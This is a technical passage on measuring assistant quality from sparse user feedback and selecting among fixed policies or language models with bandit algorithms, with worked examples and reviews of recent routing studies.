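- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict approval by recognising the kind of request, without judging the answer.
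- A user's mood from earlier turns carries over to the rating of the latest one.

They describe these biases without measuring their size, but all four could also affect a selector. If the selector chooses again at every message, Detailed may ask the clarifying question and Concise may get the thumbs-up. Using one policy for the whole conversation, and giving that policy the rating, avoids this. Delayed feedback also distorts comparisons between old and new candidates. If praise arrives within a minute and bug reports arrive after a week, any newly added policy looks good for its first week.

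The team grew more cautious after another learned score, its reward model, failed. On user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas the figure for successful versions usually stayed between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic it was only 43.7%. In an A/B test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and afterwards kept the win rates measured by that model below 65%.

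They used annotators' choices as the main reward and added only the predictions for replies and thumbs-up as extra scores for ranking. In the ranking step, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and the best-ranked answer joins the training data if it scores high enough. This limits the damage a biased signal can do, because the signal only helps choose among answers the model has already written. A selector among fixed policies has a similar limit, but that won't help if one of its policies already suits the bias, as Friendly does. The team was trying to increase engagement, and annotators judged which answer was more engaging, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a signal measures whether an answer is correct.

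### Correcting for the people who stay silent

Weighting by topic does not correct for unhappy people responding more often than happy ones. For each policy and topic, the log gives only the share of requests that drew a rating and the share of ratings that were positive. These two numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns, the quality $q$ and the response rates $r_+$ and $r_-$ of happy and unhappy people. Concise's 71 thumbs-up and 116 thumbs-down per 10,000 requests fit a quality of 71% with response rates of 1% and 4%. They fit equally well with a quality of 38% and everyone responding at 1.87%, or a quality of 90% and response rates of 0.8% and 11.6%. Collecting more ratings, however many, would not show which of these is correct.

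*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) corrects for differences in who responds by drawing on outside knowledge about how people use feedback buttons. The method sorts requests into topics automatically, then estimates quality and response rates for all topics together, so that data from other topics informs the estimates for topics with few ratings. It starts from loose priors that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but has no such prior about quality. It assumes that people rate honestly and that, within a topic, quality is the only thing about an answer that affects who responds.

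They tested it on a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, counting 7 out of 10 or better as good. The ratings were simulated. They sorted the 20,000 answers by topic and discarded almost half because they fitted no topic. Quality was 62.5%. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Most that dissatisfaction could multiply the response rate | Error of the plain average | Error after correction |
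| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no effect) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The correction makes the estimate much more accurate when the bias is strong, but less accurate when there is none. At the tenfold setting, weighting by topic without the priors still left an error of about 25 points. In 50 repetitions at that setting, the method's 95% interval always contained the true quality, but it was typically 40 points wide.

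These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so their average, 7%, was exactly the centre of the prior. For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the company's own counts, with twice the thumbs-up per request as the response rate of satisfied users and the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as the effect of dissatisfaction. They argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide. But the centres of those priors imply a quality of 50% whatever the counts are, and only the spread of the priors and differences between topics can move the estimate away from 50%.

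Using the method to choose among policies raises a more basic difficulty, because Morandi and Viswanathan expect the same priors to hold across model versions as long as the buttons stay the same, and Friendly's goodbye breaks that assumption. The company could use the method to reassure itself that 38% positive ratings don't mean 38% quality, but the intervals are too wide to rank policies that are 3 or even 11 points apart.

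### What users notice and model judges miss

Despite these faults, user feedback can help a language model fix errors it would otherwise miss, which is a good reason not to ignore users and have a model grade every answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 difficult requests, planted an error in a strong model's answer to each, and repeated this with four kinds of error. Another model then revised the answers. It fixed 86% of the errors without help and 96% with feedback explaining the fix. Even crude feedback was useful. In a smaller test, the model fixed 90% when told only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys.

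Then they asked a strong model to compare the revisions made with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time. On complaints from real conversations, the figure was 34% for the same reviser and 54% for a smaller one. Models were also worse at judging errors they could not fix unaided. The judge seemed to prefer changes of style to corrections of substance, so a selector that relied on it could favour the same policies that win undeserved approval from people.

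The result with planted errors is stronger because the feedback describes a known mistake, and human and automatic checks of whether revisions fixed it agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. Those revisions were also judged on whether they addressed the user's complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint, even if the complaint is unjustified. And improving one answer is a different task from ranking policies. Still, the study is good evidence that users catch errors that a model judge misses, so the company should keep their complaints even if it adds a judge for the many requests nobody rates.

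### Choosing a signal and checking it

For drafting, the staff assistant's best main signal is probably how much people edit its drafts, since this can be measured for most drafts they use. For code, complaints and test results are more informative, because a single wrong word can matter more than fifty clumsy ones. These measures aren't on the same scale, so the company should compare policies within each topic before combining results across topics.

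If the score has to use thumbs, the choice of denominator can change the ranking. In the example above, the number of thumbs-down per request ranks the three policies correctly, at 1.16% for Concise, 1.28% for Detailed and 1.60% for Friendly, because the goodbye only affected satisfied users. But if the goodbye also made unhappy users more forgiving, and fewer than 2.9% of them gave a thumbs-down, Friendly would rank first again.

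The company can look for such differences before trusting any score. If it assigns requests at random, Concise gets a thumbs-up on 0.71% of its requests and Friendly on 1.8%, about 2.5 times the rate. Better answers alone could explain this gap only if Concise satisfied fewer than 40% of its users, so if the company knows that Concise satisfies more, response habits must differ. The company can test this more directly by adding the goodbye to a random half of Concise's answers. Any clear difference in score then comes from the goodbye, because the answers are otherwise the same. To allow for late reactions, the company should wait equally long after every request before counting it.

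The most useful check is to choose some requests at random and press the employees who made them for an opinion, which removes most of the bias caused by who volunteers feedback. It won't stop people from deliberately falsifying feedback or liking a wrong answer, so the company still needs some careful checks of answer quality. With 300 honest and accurate replies per policy, the 11-point gap between Concise and Friendly would be nearly three standard errors, while the 3-point gap between Concise and Detailed would be less than one.

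## Switching among fixed policies with a bandit algorithm

Once the company has a score, it needs a rule that uses the results so far to pick a policy for the next request. The three best-known rules are UCB, Thompson sampling and EXP3. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists routing between language models and personalised model selection as current uses of bandit algorithms. To compare the three rules, we start with the simplest case, in which the policies stay fixed, conditions don't change, the selector treats all requests alike, and every answer gets an honest rating of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

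### UCB: the average plus a bonus for uncertainty

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The standard version, UCB1, tries each candidate once. After that, it computes a total for each candidate before every choice and uses the one with the highest total:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the candidate's average score so far, $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the selector has used it, and $t$ is the number of ratings. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the selector uses the candidate and grows slowly while the candidate goes unused, so the selector eventually returns to every candidate.

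| Policy | Uses | Average | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 60 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| Detailed | 30 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Friendly | 10 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

Friendly gets the next request, even though its average is the lowest. If it keeps succeeding 60% of the time, it gets about 14 requests in a row before Detailed overtakes it. No success rate can exceed 1, so totals this high only mean the formula doesn't yet rule anything out.

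The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from the truth. Slivkins uses the total number of requests $T$ in place of $t$, which makes it almost certain that every average stays within its bonus of the true value throughout. In that case, the selector can't use a bad candidate very often. If it picks a worse candidate $a$, then $a$'s total must be at least as high as the best candidate's total, which is at least $\mu^*$. But $a$'s total is also at most its true average plus twice its bonus. The gap $\Delta(a)$ is therefore no larger than twice the bonus:

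$$\Delta(a) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}} \quad\text{and so}\quad n(a) \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta(a)^2}$$

Each use adds $\Delta(a)$ to the regret, so this candidate contributes at most about $8\ln T/\Delta(a)$, which grows only logarithmically in $T$. This bound is useless when the gap is tiny, but a second bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for $K$ candidates, holds for any gaps. Slivkins also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case.

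For the staff assistant, the first bound is very loose. Over 10,000 requests, it allows about 6,100 uses of Friendly and 82,000 of Detailed. If each policy's average stayed at its true value, UCB1 would actually use Concise about 6,600 times, Detailed 2,700 times and Friendly 700 times, for a regret of about 157 successes, compared with 467 for an even split. Slivkins notes that later analyses allow a multiplier just above 1 under the square root instead of 2, which would reduce the regret to about 113.

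### Thompson sampling: a draw from each belief

Thompson sampling keeps a belief about each policy's success rate, in the form of a probability distribution. For each request, it draws one value at random from each belief and uses the policy with the highest draw. The rating then updates that policy's belief. With successes and failures, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. If the selector starts with no opinion and has seen $s_a$ successes and $f_a$ failures from policy $a$, the rule is

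$$\tilde\mu(a) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s_a,\; 1+f_a), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \tilde\mu(a)$$

With the same 100 ratings, Concise has the highest draw about 51% of the time, Detailed 30% and Friendly 19%. Each policy's chance of getting the next request is the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. The company can include pilot data by adding it to $s_a$ and $f_a$ as pseudo-observations.

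The same method works with other kinds of belief. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), which adapts language-model agents during use, draws the weights of a linear model from a normal distribution. A scale setting widens the spread of the draws, which increases exploration.

Random draws are particularly useful when ratings arrive late. Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 requests a day and the ratings come in overnight. UCB1's totals hardly change during the day, so it sends all 1,000 requests to Friendly, at a cost of 110 successes compared with Concise. Thompson sampling divides them among the three policies and loses about 30. (A version of UCB that counts requests still awaiting a rating would also avoid most of the loss.)

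In this simple case, Thompson sampling has regret bounds similar to UCB's. One common bound, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, applies to Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior on success rates, so it guarantees little if the prior is concentrated on the wrong rates. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) proves a related bound for candidates that are still learning, with an extra term to account for their learning.

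### EXP3: random choice with weighted updates

Both UCB and Thompson sampling assume that each policy's results come from a fixed distribution. EXP3 doesn't need this assumption. Crankshaw and colleagues used it in Clipper in 2016, as the option for choosing a single model per query. Each model $i$ starts with a weight $s_i = 1$, and the selector picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

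It then observes a loss $L$ between 0 and 1 and updates only the chosen model's weight:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i\, e^{-\eta L / p_i}$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how strongly the selector reacts to each result. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and all three staff policies start with a probability of one third. If Friendly gets the first request and fails, the update treats its loss as 3, and its weight falls to 0.74. Its probability drops to 27%, and the others rise to 36.5% each. If Friendly succeeds, the probabilities stay the same.

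Dividing by $p_i$ is the same correction as in the inverse-propensity estimate, and it can cause large swings in the probabilities. If Friendly's probability is 2%, one failure counts as 50, and with $\eta = 0.1$ its probability drops to about 1 in 7,300. If Friendly later improved, the algorithm could take a very long time to detect it. A smaller $\eta$ or a guaranteed minimum probability for every policy prevents this collapse.

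With the best choice of $\eta$, EXP3's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ for any sequence of scores, as long as the scores don't depend on the selector's random choices. For three policies and 10,000 requests, the best $\eta$ is about 0.0086 and the bound is 257 successes. Crankshaw and colleagues overstate EXP3's guarantees when they write that these ensure quick convergence to an optimal solution. A loss of 257 in 10,000 is 2.6 percentage points, nearly the whole gap between Concise and Detailed, so a selector could stay within the bound even if it had barely learned to tell them apart.

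EXP3 does not assume that a model's results stay stable, and the test with a sabotaged model shows the advantage of this. Over all 20,000 queries, EXP3 had a lower error rate than any of the five models would have had alone.

EXP3 also records the exact propensity of every choice, which the company can later use to estimate how another selector would have done. With Thompson sampling, the company has to estimate the propensities by repeating the draws many times. UCB normally gives one candidate a probability of 1 and the others 0, so its log is much less useful for evaluating other selectors.

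### What a small gap costs

None of these algorithms can quickly tell two similar policies apart. The usual sample-size formula for comparing success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at 5% significance and 80% power, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

A test at 5% significance reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists, and at 80% power it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The company needs about 3,700 ratings of each policy to tell Concise's 71% from Detailed's 68%. It needs only about 290 of each to tell Concise from Friendly, because that gap is larger and the required number falls roughly with the square of the gap.

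If users rate 1% of answers, each policy must answer 370,000 requests to collect 3,700 ratings. At 10,000 requests a month, comparing Concise and Detailed would take more than six years. Sending half of the requests to Detailed would produce about 11,100 fewer successes than sending them all to Concise.

Sparse ratings also mean that each step of exploration takes more requests and loses more successes. In the UCB example, Friendly needed about 14 more ratings before Detailed overtook it. At one rating per hundred requests, that means 1,400 requests and 154 lost successes.

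Better algorithms waste fewer rounds, but they still need enough feedback to tell policies apart. Slivkins considers a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$. Any rule that correctly identifies which coin it is 99% of the time needs more than $1/(4\epsilon^2)$ flips. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which helps users find a language model that suits them, gives the same $1/\epsilon^2$ growth for a standard form of UCB. It proposes letting users describe what they want in words. Informative comments reduce the number of rounds the selector needs, and the analysis bounds the extra regret from misleading ones.

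Choosing carefully what to judge can also help. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) tests a method for finding the best language model on a small budget. On several sets of questions, with budgets from 65 to 200, the method's regret was at most about half that of the strongest rival.

The staff company could also have both policies answer the same requests and pay for a trusted check of each pair of answers. Only requests on which one policy succeeds and the other fails help rank them. In the best case for this method, the policy that is weaker on a topic never succeeds on a request where the stronger one fails. The two then differ on 18% of requests, and the company needs about 1,560 pairs, which is well below 3,700 but still a lot of careful checking for a 3-point difference.

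### Choosing among robot controllers

In 2023, Li and colleagues provided some early evidence that a bandit algorithm can find a good policy among several trained ones. On each task, the bandit algorithm UCB picked one of the five candidates for every episode, and the score was task success minus the penalty for disagreements. The table compares UCB with choosing the model that predicted the highest value for itself and with choosing at random.

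| Task | UCB | Highest predicted value | Random choice | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

UCB came close to the best model's score within about 100 episodes on every task. The simpler rule of trusting predicted values did just as well on Hopper and nearly as well on traffic lights, but it did badly on the other two tasks. Without live results, the company could not have known whether the simpler rule would work on its task.

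The scores in the table average only the last ten episodes, so they leave out most of the score lost to exploration. On Walker2d, the five models scored 0.70, 0.64, 0.56, 0.24 and 0.21. With these averages, UCB would give about 45 of the first 100 episodes to the four worse models and lose about 6 of the 70 points that the best model would earn. Testing each model 20 times would lose 23 points.

There are two reasons 100 episodes were enough here, while the staff assistant needs thousands of ratings. First, an episode can last 1,000 steps, so its score contains far more information than a single thumbs-up. Second, UCB could score well without distinguishing between the closest models. On HalfCheetah, the top three were within about 0.02 of each other, so choosing the wrong one of them would have barely lowered the score.

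Li and colleagues used a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n}$, without the logarithm. This bonus is smaller than UCB1's, so it wastes fewer trials, but it doesn't grow while a candidate is idle. If Concise succeeded on only 3 of its first 10 requests, its total would be 0.62, and the selector would never return to it as long as Detailed kept succeeding 68% of the time. The probability of such a bad start is less than 1%.

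### Choosing among writing policies

In their 200-request experiment in January 2026, Misra and colleagues tested UCB on three language-model policies trained on user edits. The imitation policy learned to write the edited versions. The preference policy learned to favour each edited version over the original, and the joint policy combined both objectives. The simulated user in the test made every correction, even when the training log came from a user who made only some of them (the partial log in the table).

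The table gives the average edit cost over three runs, where lower is better. The last column is the worst shortfall against the best method across the four settings.

| Method | Summaries, thorough log | Summaries, partial log | Emails, thorough log | Emails, partial log | Worst shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 | 0.577 |
| Preference | 1.079 | 0.827 | **0.337** | **0.337** | 0.870 |
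| Joint | **0.209** | **0.359** | 0.344 | 0.486 | 0.161 |
| UCB selector | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 | **0.159** |

The selector had the lowest worst-case shortfall, 0.159 against 0.161 for joint training, but the difference is well within the noise, since the selector's standard deviation across runs was 0.04. The size of the lead also depends on how one computes the shortfall. Taking the worst gap from the averages in the table gives 0.084 for the selector and 0.150 for joint training, a much larger lead. The published figures are probably higher because they average the worst gap from each run.

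For emails with the thorough log, the selector's average cost was higher than that of each of the three policies it was choosing among. Mixing policies can't be worse on average than using the worst of them throughout, so this must be chance, and it shows how noisy the experiment was. In the other three settings, the selector did better than an equal mix of the three policies. When another language model played the user, the selector's worst shortfall was slightly lower than joint training's (0.086 against 0.096), but that difference is also within the noise.

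Misra and colleagues point out that UCB must do worse than a policy that is always best, because it sends some requests to the others. For summaries, the joint policy was the best with both logs, and UCB's edit cost was 0.068 and 0.082 higher. For emails with the partial log, the joint policy was the worst of the three, and UCB avoided most of the extra edit cost. UCB therefore gave some protection against choosing the wrong policy, but it had to explore to do so. On this evidence, joint training protects about equally well and requires no exploration after deployment.

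### When to keep switching and when to commit

Whether the company should keep switching depends on how many ratings it expects to get while the candidates stay in use. Suppose every request gets a rating. The company could try each of the three policies 290 times, then commit to the one with the highest average. It would choose Detailed by mistake about 22% of the time. Over 10,000 requests, the expected regret of this test is about 100 successes, compared with 157 for UCB1 and 113 with the smaller bonus. Over 100,000 requests, a mistaken choice would affect many more requests, so the test's expected regret rises to about 700, compared with about 480 for UCB1.

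A short test can therefore be better than a bandit algorithm, but only if the company picks a sensible length. With 1,000 trials of each policy, the company would lose 140 successes during the test alone, and the expected regret over 10,000 requests would be about 155, much the same as UCB1's. Successive Elimination, a compromise that Slivkins describes, tests all remaining candidates equally and drops one when the top of its confidence interval falls below the bottom of another's. Its regret bounds are of the same order as UCB1's, and it is easy for the operator to follow. But with the confidence intervals from the proof, it would drop Friendly only after about 6,100 uses, so a company would want narrower intervals and would have to accept more risk of dropping the wrong policy.

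Online switching is most useful when nobody can predict which policy will perform best, the differences in performance are large, and feedback arrives for most requests. It also helps if a bad answer does little harm. A writing assistant that can measure edits on nearly every draft may meet these conditions.

The staff assistant doesn't meet these conditions if it relies only on thumbs from 1% of requests. It would collect about 1,200 ratings a year. Split equally between two policies, these are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 7 points, so the company could rule out Friendly but probably couldn't rank Concise and Detailed. The company should run a limited test, drop Friendly, and keep Concise as the default unless it gets better evidence. Further trials would be more useful on code requests alone, where Detailed leads by 25 points and about 55 ratings of each policy would be enough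 to detect that lead.

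## Choosing a different policy for different requests

In the running example, using Concise for drafting and Detailed for code succeeds on 78.5% of requests, compared with 71% for Concise alone. A selector that uses what it knows about a request before choosing is called a *contextual bandit*. Its regret compares each choice with the best candidate for that particular context:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\mu(x_t, a^*(x_t)) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

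Here $\mu(x,a)$ is candidate $a$'s average score on requests with context $x$, and $a^*(x)$ is the best candidate for that context. By this measure, using Concise for every request loses 25 points on each code request.

### What each distinction costs

The simplest contextual selector keeps separate averages for drafting and code and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on each. Each average then uses fewer ratings, but the split still makes learning easier in this example because the gaps within each topic are much larger than the 3-point gap overall. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the company needs about 135 ratings of each policy on drafting, where Concise leads by 15 points, and about 55 of each on code. If it divides requests evenly between the two policies, about 390 ratings are enough for both topics, compared with 7,400 to rank the overall averages. At 1,200 ratings a year,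 collecting 390 takes four months.

Now suppose the company also chooses a policy separately for each of its ten departments, which are equally large and in fact have identical needs. It then needs ten times as many ratings, which take over three years to collect. After the first year, each department has about 42 drafting ratings per policy, and Detailed will be ahead of Concise on drafting by luck in roughly one department in twenty. In general, running a separate selector for each of $M$ equally common contexts multiplies the worst-case regret by about $\sqrt{M}$.

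### LinUCB: one linear model per candidate

Separate averages also waste information. If Detailed does well on code in nine departments, it will probably do well in the tenth, but a selector that keeps 20 separate averages can't use those results to estimate its score there. LinUCB avoids this by describing each request as a list of numbers, called features, and fitting a linear model for each candidate that predicts its score from them. With one weight for topic, one for each department beyond the first, and a constant, each candidate needs 11 weights instead of 20 averages. If the company adds ten job grades, each candidate needs 20 weights instead of 200 averages.

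For each candidate $a$, the selector stores a matrix $A_a$, which records the kinds of request the candidate has answered, and a vector $b_a$, which records how well it did on them. At the start, $A_a = \lambda I$ and $b_a = 0$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps early estimates from swinging wildly. When a request with features $x$ arrives, the selector computes

$$\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a, \qquad \text{total}(a) = x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

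and uses the candidate with the highest total. The first term is the predicted score. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the candidate has answered few requests like this one, and $\alpha$ determines how much the bonus counts. After the rating $r$ comes in, the selector updates only the candidate it used:

$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + xx^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r\,x$$

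Suppose the features are a constant 1 and a number that is 1 for code and 0 for drafting. Concise has succeeded on 32 of 40 drafting requests and 10 of 20 code requests. Detailed has succeeded on 13 of 20 drafting requests and 3 of 4 code requests. With $\lambda = \alpha = 1$, the totals are as follows.

| Request | Policy | Predicted score | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Concise | 0.77 | 0.15 | **0.93** |
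| Drafting | Detailed | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Code | Concise | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Code | Detailed | 0.72 | 0.45 | **1.17** |

Detailed gets the next code request. If it fails, its total for code drops to 1.01, still well above Concise's. Detailed's predicted score on drafting also drops, from 0.624 to 0.618, because the two topics share the constant.

A linear model can only add effects together. If Detailed helped with code in general but confused senior developers, the selector could not learn this from separate features for topic and seniority. Someone would have to add a feature for the combination of the two.

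The context can also describe a situation instead of a request. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, the study of bold and cautious control policies, uses LinUCB as its selector, with the simulated robot's current state as the features.

### EXP4: learning which rule to trust

Sometimes the company already has several rules for choosing and doesn't know which is best. EXP4 extends EXP3 to this case by keeping a weight $w_i$ for each rule instead of each candidate. Rule $i$ recommends candidate $a$ with probability $\xi_i(a)$, and the selector mixes the recommendations in proportion to the weights:

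$$p(a) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\xi_i(a)$$

It draws a candidate $a_t$ from these probabilities, observes the loss $L$, and lowers the weight of every rule that favoured that candidate:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(-\eta\,\frac{\xi_i(a_t)\,L}{p(a_t)}\right)$$

Suppose the company has three rules with equal starting weights: always Concise, always Detailed, and choose by topic. For a code request, the last two both recommend Detailed, so the selector uses it with probability two thirds. If Detailed fails and $\eta = 0.1$, the weights of both rules drop to 0.86, while the weight of "always Concise" stays at 1. A single rating thus gives information about every rule that recommended the policy used.

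With $N$ rules, $K$ candidates and the best $\eta$, the expected regret against the best rule is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$. For three rules and 10,000 rated requests, the bound is 257 successes, the same as EXP3's bound for three policies. For a hundred rules it is only 526, less than the 750 successes that choosing by topic gains over Concise. Because the bound grows so slowly with the number of rules, the company can include many speculative ones. But EXP4 can't do much better than the best rule on the list, so it won't learn to choose by topic unless someone thinks to include such a rule.

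### When the feedback is a choice between two answers

*Dueling bandits* learn from comparisons. The selector picks two candidates, the user sees both answers to the same request, and the only feedback is which one the user preferred. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, apply a contextual version to choosing among language models. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, with scores that depend on the request, and charge each round with the average shortfall of the two candidates:

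$$R(T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\delta_t + \delta'_t\bigr)$$

Here $\delta_t$ and $\delta'_t$ are the amounts by which the two candidates' scores on request $t$ fall short of the best candidate's. If the staff assistant shows answers from Concise and Detailed to a code request, the shortfalls are 0.25 and 0, so the regret is 0.125. The formula is a little odd for an assistant, since an employee who sees both answers can use the better one. The employee's real loss is the time spent reading a second answer, which the formula leaves out. Comparisons also measure only differences, so the company can't learn from them that both policies are failing.

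The selection algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling. It maintains a probability distribution over the weights of a linear model, draws two sets of weights from it, and selects the candidate that each set scores highest. To encourage exploration, an extra term favours weights that predict a higher score for some candidate than for the other draw's past selections. As the distribution narrows, the two draws increasingly lead to the same candidate.

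The algorithm needs good features. When Chiang and colleagues described requests and models with a general-purpose text embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text), regret kept rising at almost the same rate, so the algorithm barely learned. They then retrained smaller embedding models to separate kinds of task and described each language model by the tasks it was good at. This version learned faster on two collections of stored answers, RouterBench and MixInstruct.

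The RouterBench result is weaker than it looks because the selector started with much of what it was supposed to learn. Each language model's description included its performance on every task, and the simulated users' preferences came from the same performance data. A harder test withheld one task's performance figures and introduced its questions partway through, and the retrained embeddings still did better than the general-purpose embedding.

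### Starting from complete answers

Before launch, a company can run every candidate model on the same requests and grade all the answers. *OrcaRouter*, a report by the company Continuum AI, describes a LinUCB router that starts this way. The router computes 424 features for each request, of which 40 are hand-designed, such as length and formatting cues, and 384 come from an embedding. Because every model is graded on every request, the developers can fit the router's weights for all the models at once. After that, the router can stay fixed or use feedback to keep updating its weights for whichever model it chooses.

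An offline start matters a lot with this many features, because three staff policies with 424 weights each would require learning 1,272 weights from 1,200 ratings a year.

The developers tested the router with ten language models on RouterArena, a public set of 8,400 questions. The score combines accuracy with cost.

| Router | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Best single model for everything | 70.31 |
| LinUCB with bandit feedback only | 69.81 |
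| Best of three variants with other ways of exploring | 70.74 |
| Submitted router, with offline start | 72.08 |
| Best linear fit to the complete results on the test questions | 74.05 |
| Best model for each question, known in advance | 80.72 |

Without the offline start, standard LinUCB did no better than the best single model. The submitted router did better, but closed only about a sixth of the gap between that model and a perfect choice on every question. It also learned from extra prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the offline start. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.5%, while the cost per thousand questions rose from $0.10 to $1.00. The "online" updates came from stored results, and the developers froze the router for the test.

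Rephrasing a question also changed the router's chosen model 16.7% of the time. This is a nuisance for ordinary users, and an attacker could exploit it by crafting inputs that mislead the router. Resolving near-ties in favor of the model with the better average on the training data reduced the rate of changes to 2.4%. It also lowered the score by about 0.86 points, nearly half the submitted router's lead over the best single model.

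### Choosing which answers to have judged

For operators who can pay for only a few judgements, *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* has the selector pick the candidate's past request that most increases the determinant of $A_a$, a measure of how much the selector has learned across all kinds of request. Since

$$\det(A_a + xx^\top) = \det(A_a)\,\bigl(1 + x^\top A_a^{-1}x\bigr)$$

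this is the past request for which LinUCB's uncertainty bonus would be largest. In the worked example, the selector would ask about one of Detailed's code answers, because it has seen only four of them rated.

The researchers simulated 60,000 requests to six language models, using stored answers that GPT-4 had graded. The baseline had the current answer judged whenever a judgement was due. The table shows the regret.

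| Judgements | Choosing from past answers | Judging the current answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Choosing carefully reduced regret by a quarter with 5,000 judgements or more, but by only about 5% with 1,000. The smaller number is closest to the situation of the staff assistant, which gets ratings on 1% of requests. The method also needs a judge who can assess old answers, but an employee may not remember what was wrong with last month's memo.

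The same experiment gives a stronger argument for grading every candidate on the same request. With judgements of all six models on 1,000 requests, regret was only 673. These 6,000 judgements worked better than 20,000 judgements of single answers. When every candidate is graded, the selector also doesn't have to use a weaker model to learn about it.

### Quality, cost and the individual user

A router that learns one fixed balance of quality and cost has to learn again when the operator's budget changes. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, make the balance part of the context. The score is

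$$r = w_q\,q - w_c \min(c/\tau, 1)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $c$ its price and $\tau$ a cap on the price, and the weights $w_q$ and $w_c$ add up to 1. During training, they draw the weights at random for each request, and a small neural network learns to choose a model from the request and the weights together. An operator can then change the weights at any time without retraining.

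The experiment used stored results for every model but gave the router only the result for the model it chose. On five kinds of task, the router averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model, GPT-4. The whole gain came from one set of factual questions, on which the router scored 43.0% and GPT-4 29.2%. On the other four tasks, the router averaged 81.2% and GPT-4 81.3%. Across these five tasks and three that were new to the router, it cost a seventh as much as GPT-4 and scored about 2 points higher.

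Wei and colleagues also tried LinUCB, which averaged 0.617 where their own method averaged 0.743. They attribute the gap to LinUCB's assumption that scores depend linearly on the features, but a linear version of their router, trained with their method, reached 0.740. How a router is trained may therefore matter more than whether it is linear. Their method went through the training data 100 times, while a live selector sees each request once. LinUCB also chose cheaper models, so part of its lower quality came from spending less.

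*CUPID in the Model Zoo* works at a different level, finding one language model for a person to keep using. It shows answers from two models at a time and keeps a probability $b(z)$ for each hidden goal $z$ that the user might have, such as low price or speed. A model's total starts from

$$\sum_z b(z)\,\bigl(\hat\mu_z(a) + \beta\,\hat\sigma_z(a)\bigr)$$

where $\hat\mu_z(a)$ is how well the model seems to suit that goal, $\hat\sigma_z(a)$ is the uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The system then adds a bonus for models that fit the user's written comments and subtracts a penalty for expensive ones, which grows when spending runs ahead of the budget. Each choice the user makes updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

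Of these five language-model studies, only CUPID used real people; the other four replayed stored or benchmark answers. Each of 51 participants tried CUPID and a rival method based on the public ranking site LMArena, without knowing which was which, then rated the model each method picked. CUPID's pick got the higher quality rating from 43% of participants and the lower from 33%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). CUPID did clearly better on value for money, where 59% rated its pick higher and 12% rated it lower. But the rival method was designed without regard to cost, and participants saw how much each system had cost before they rated it.

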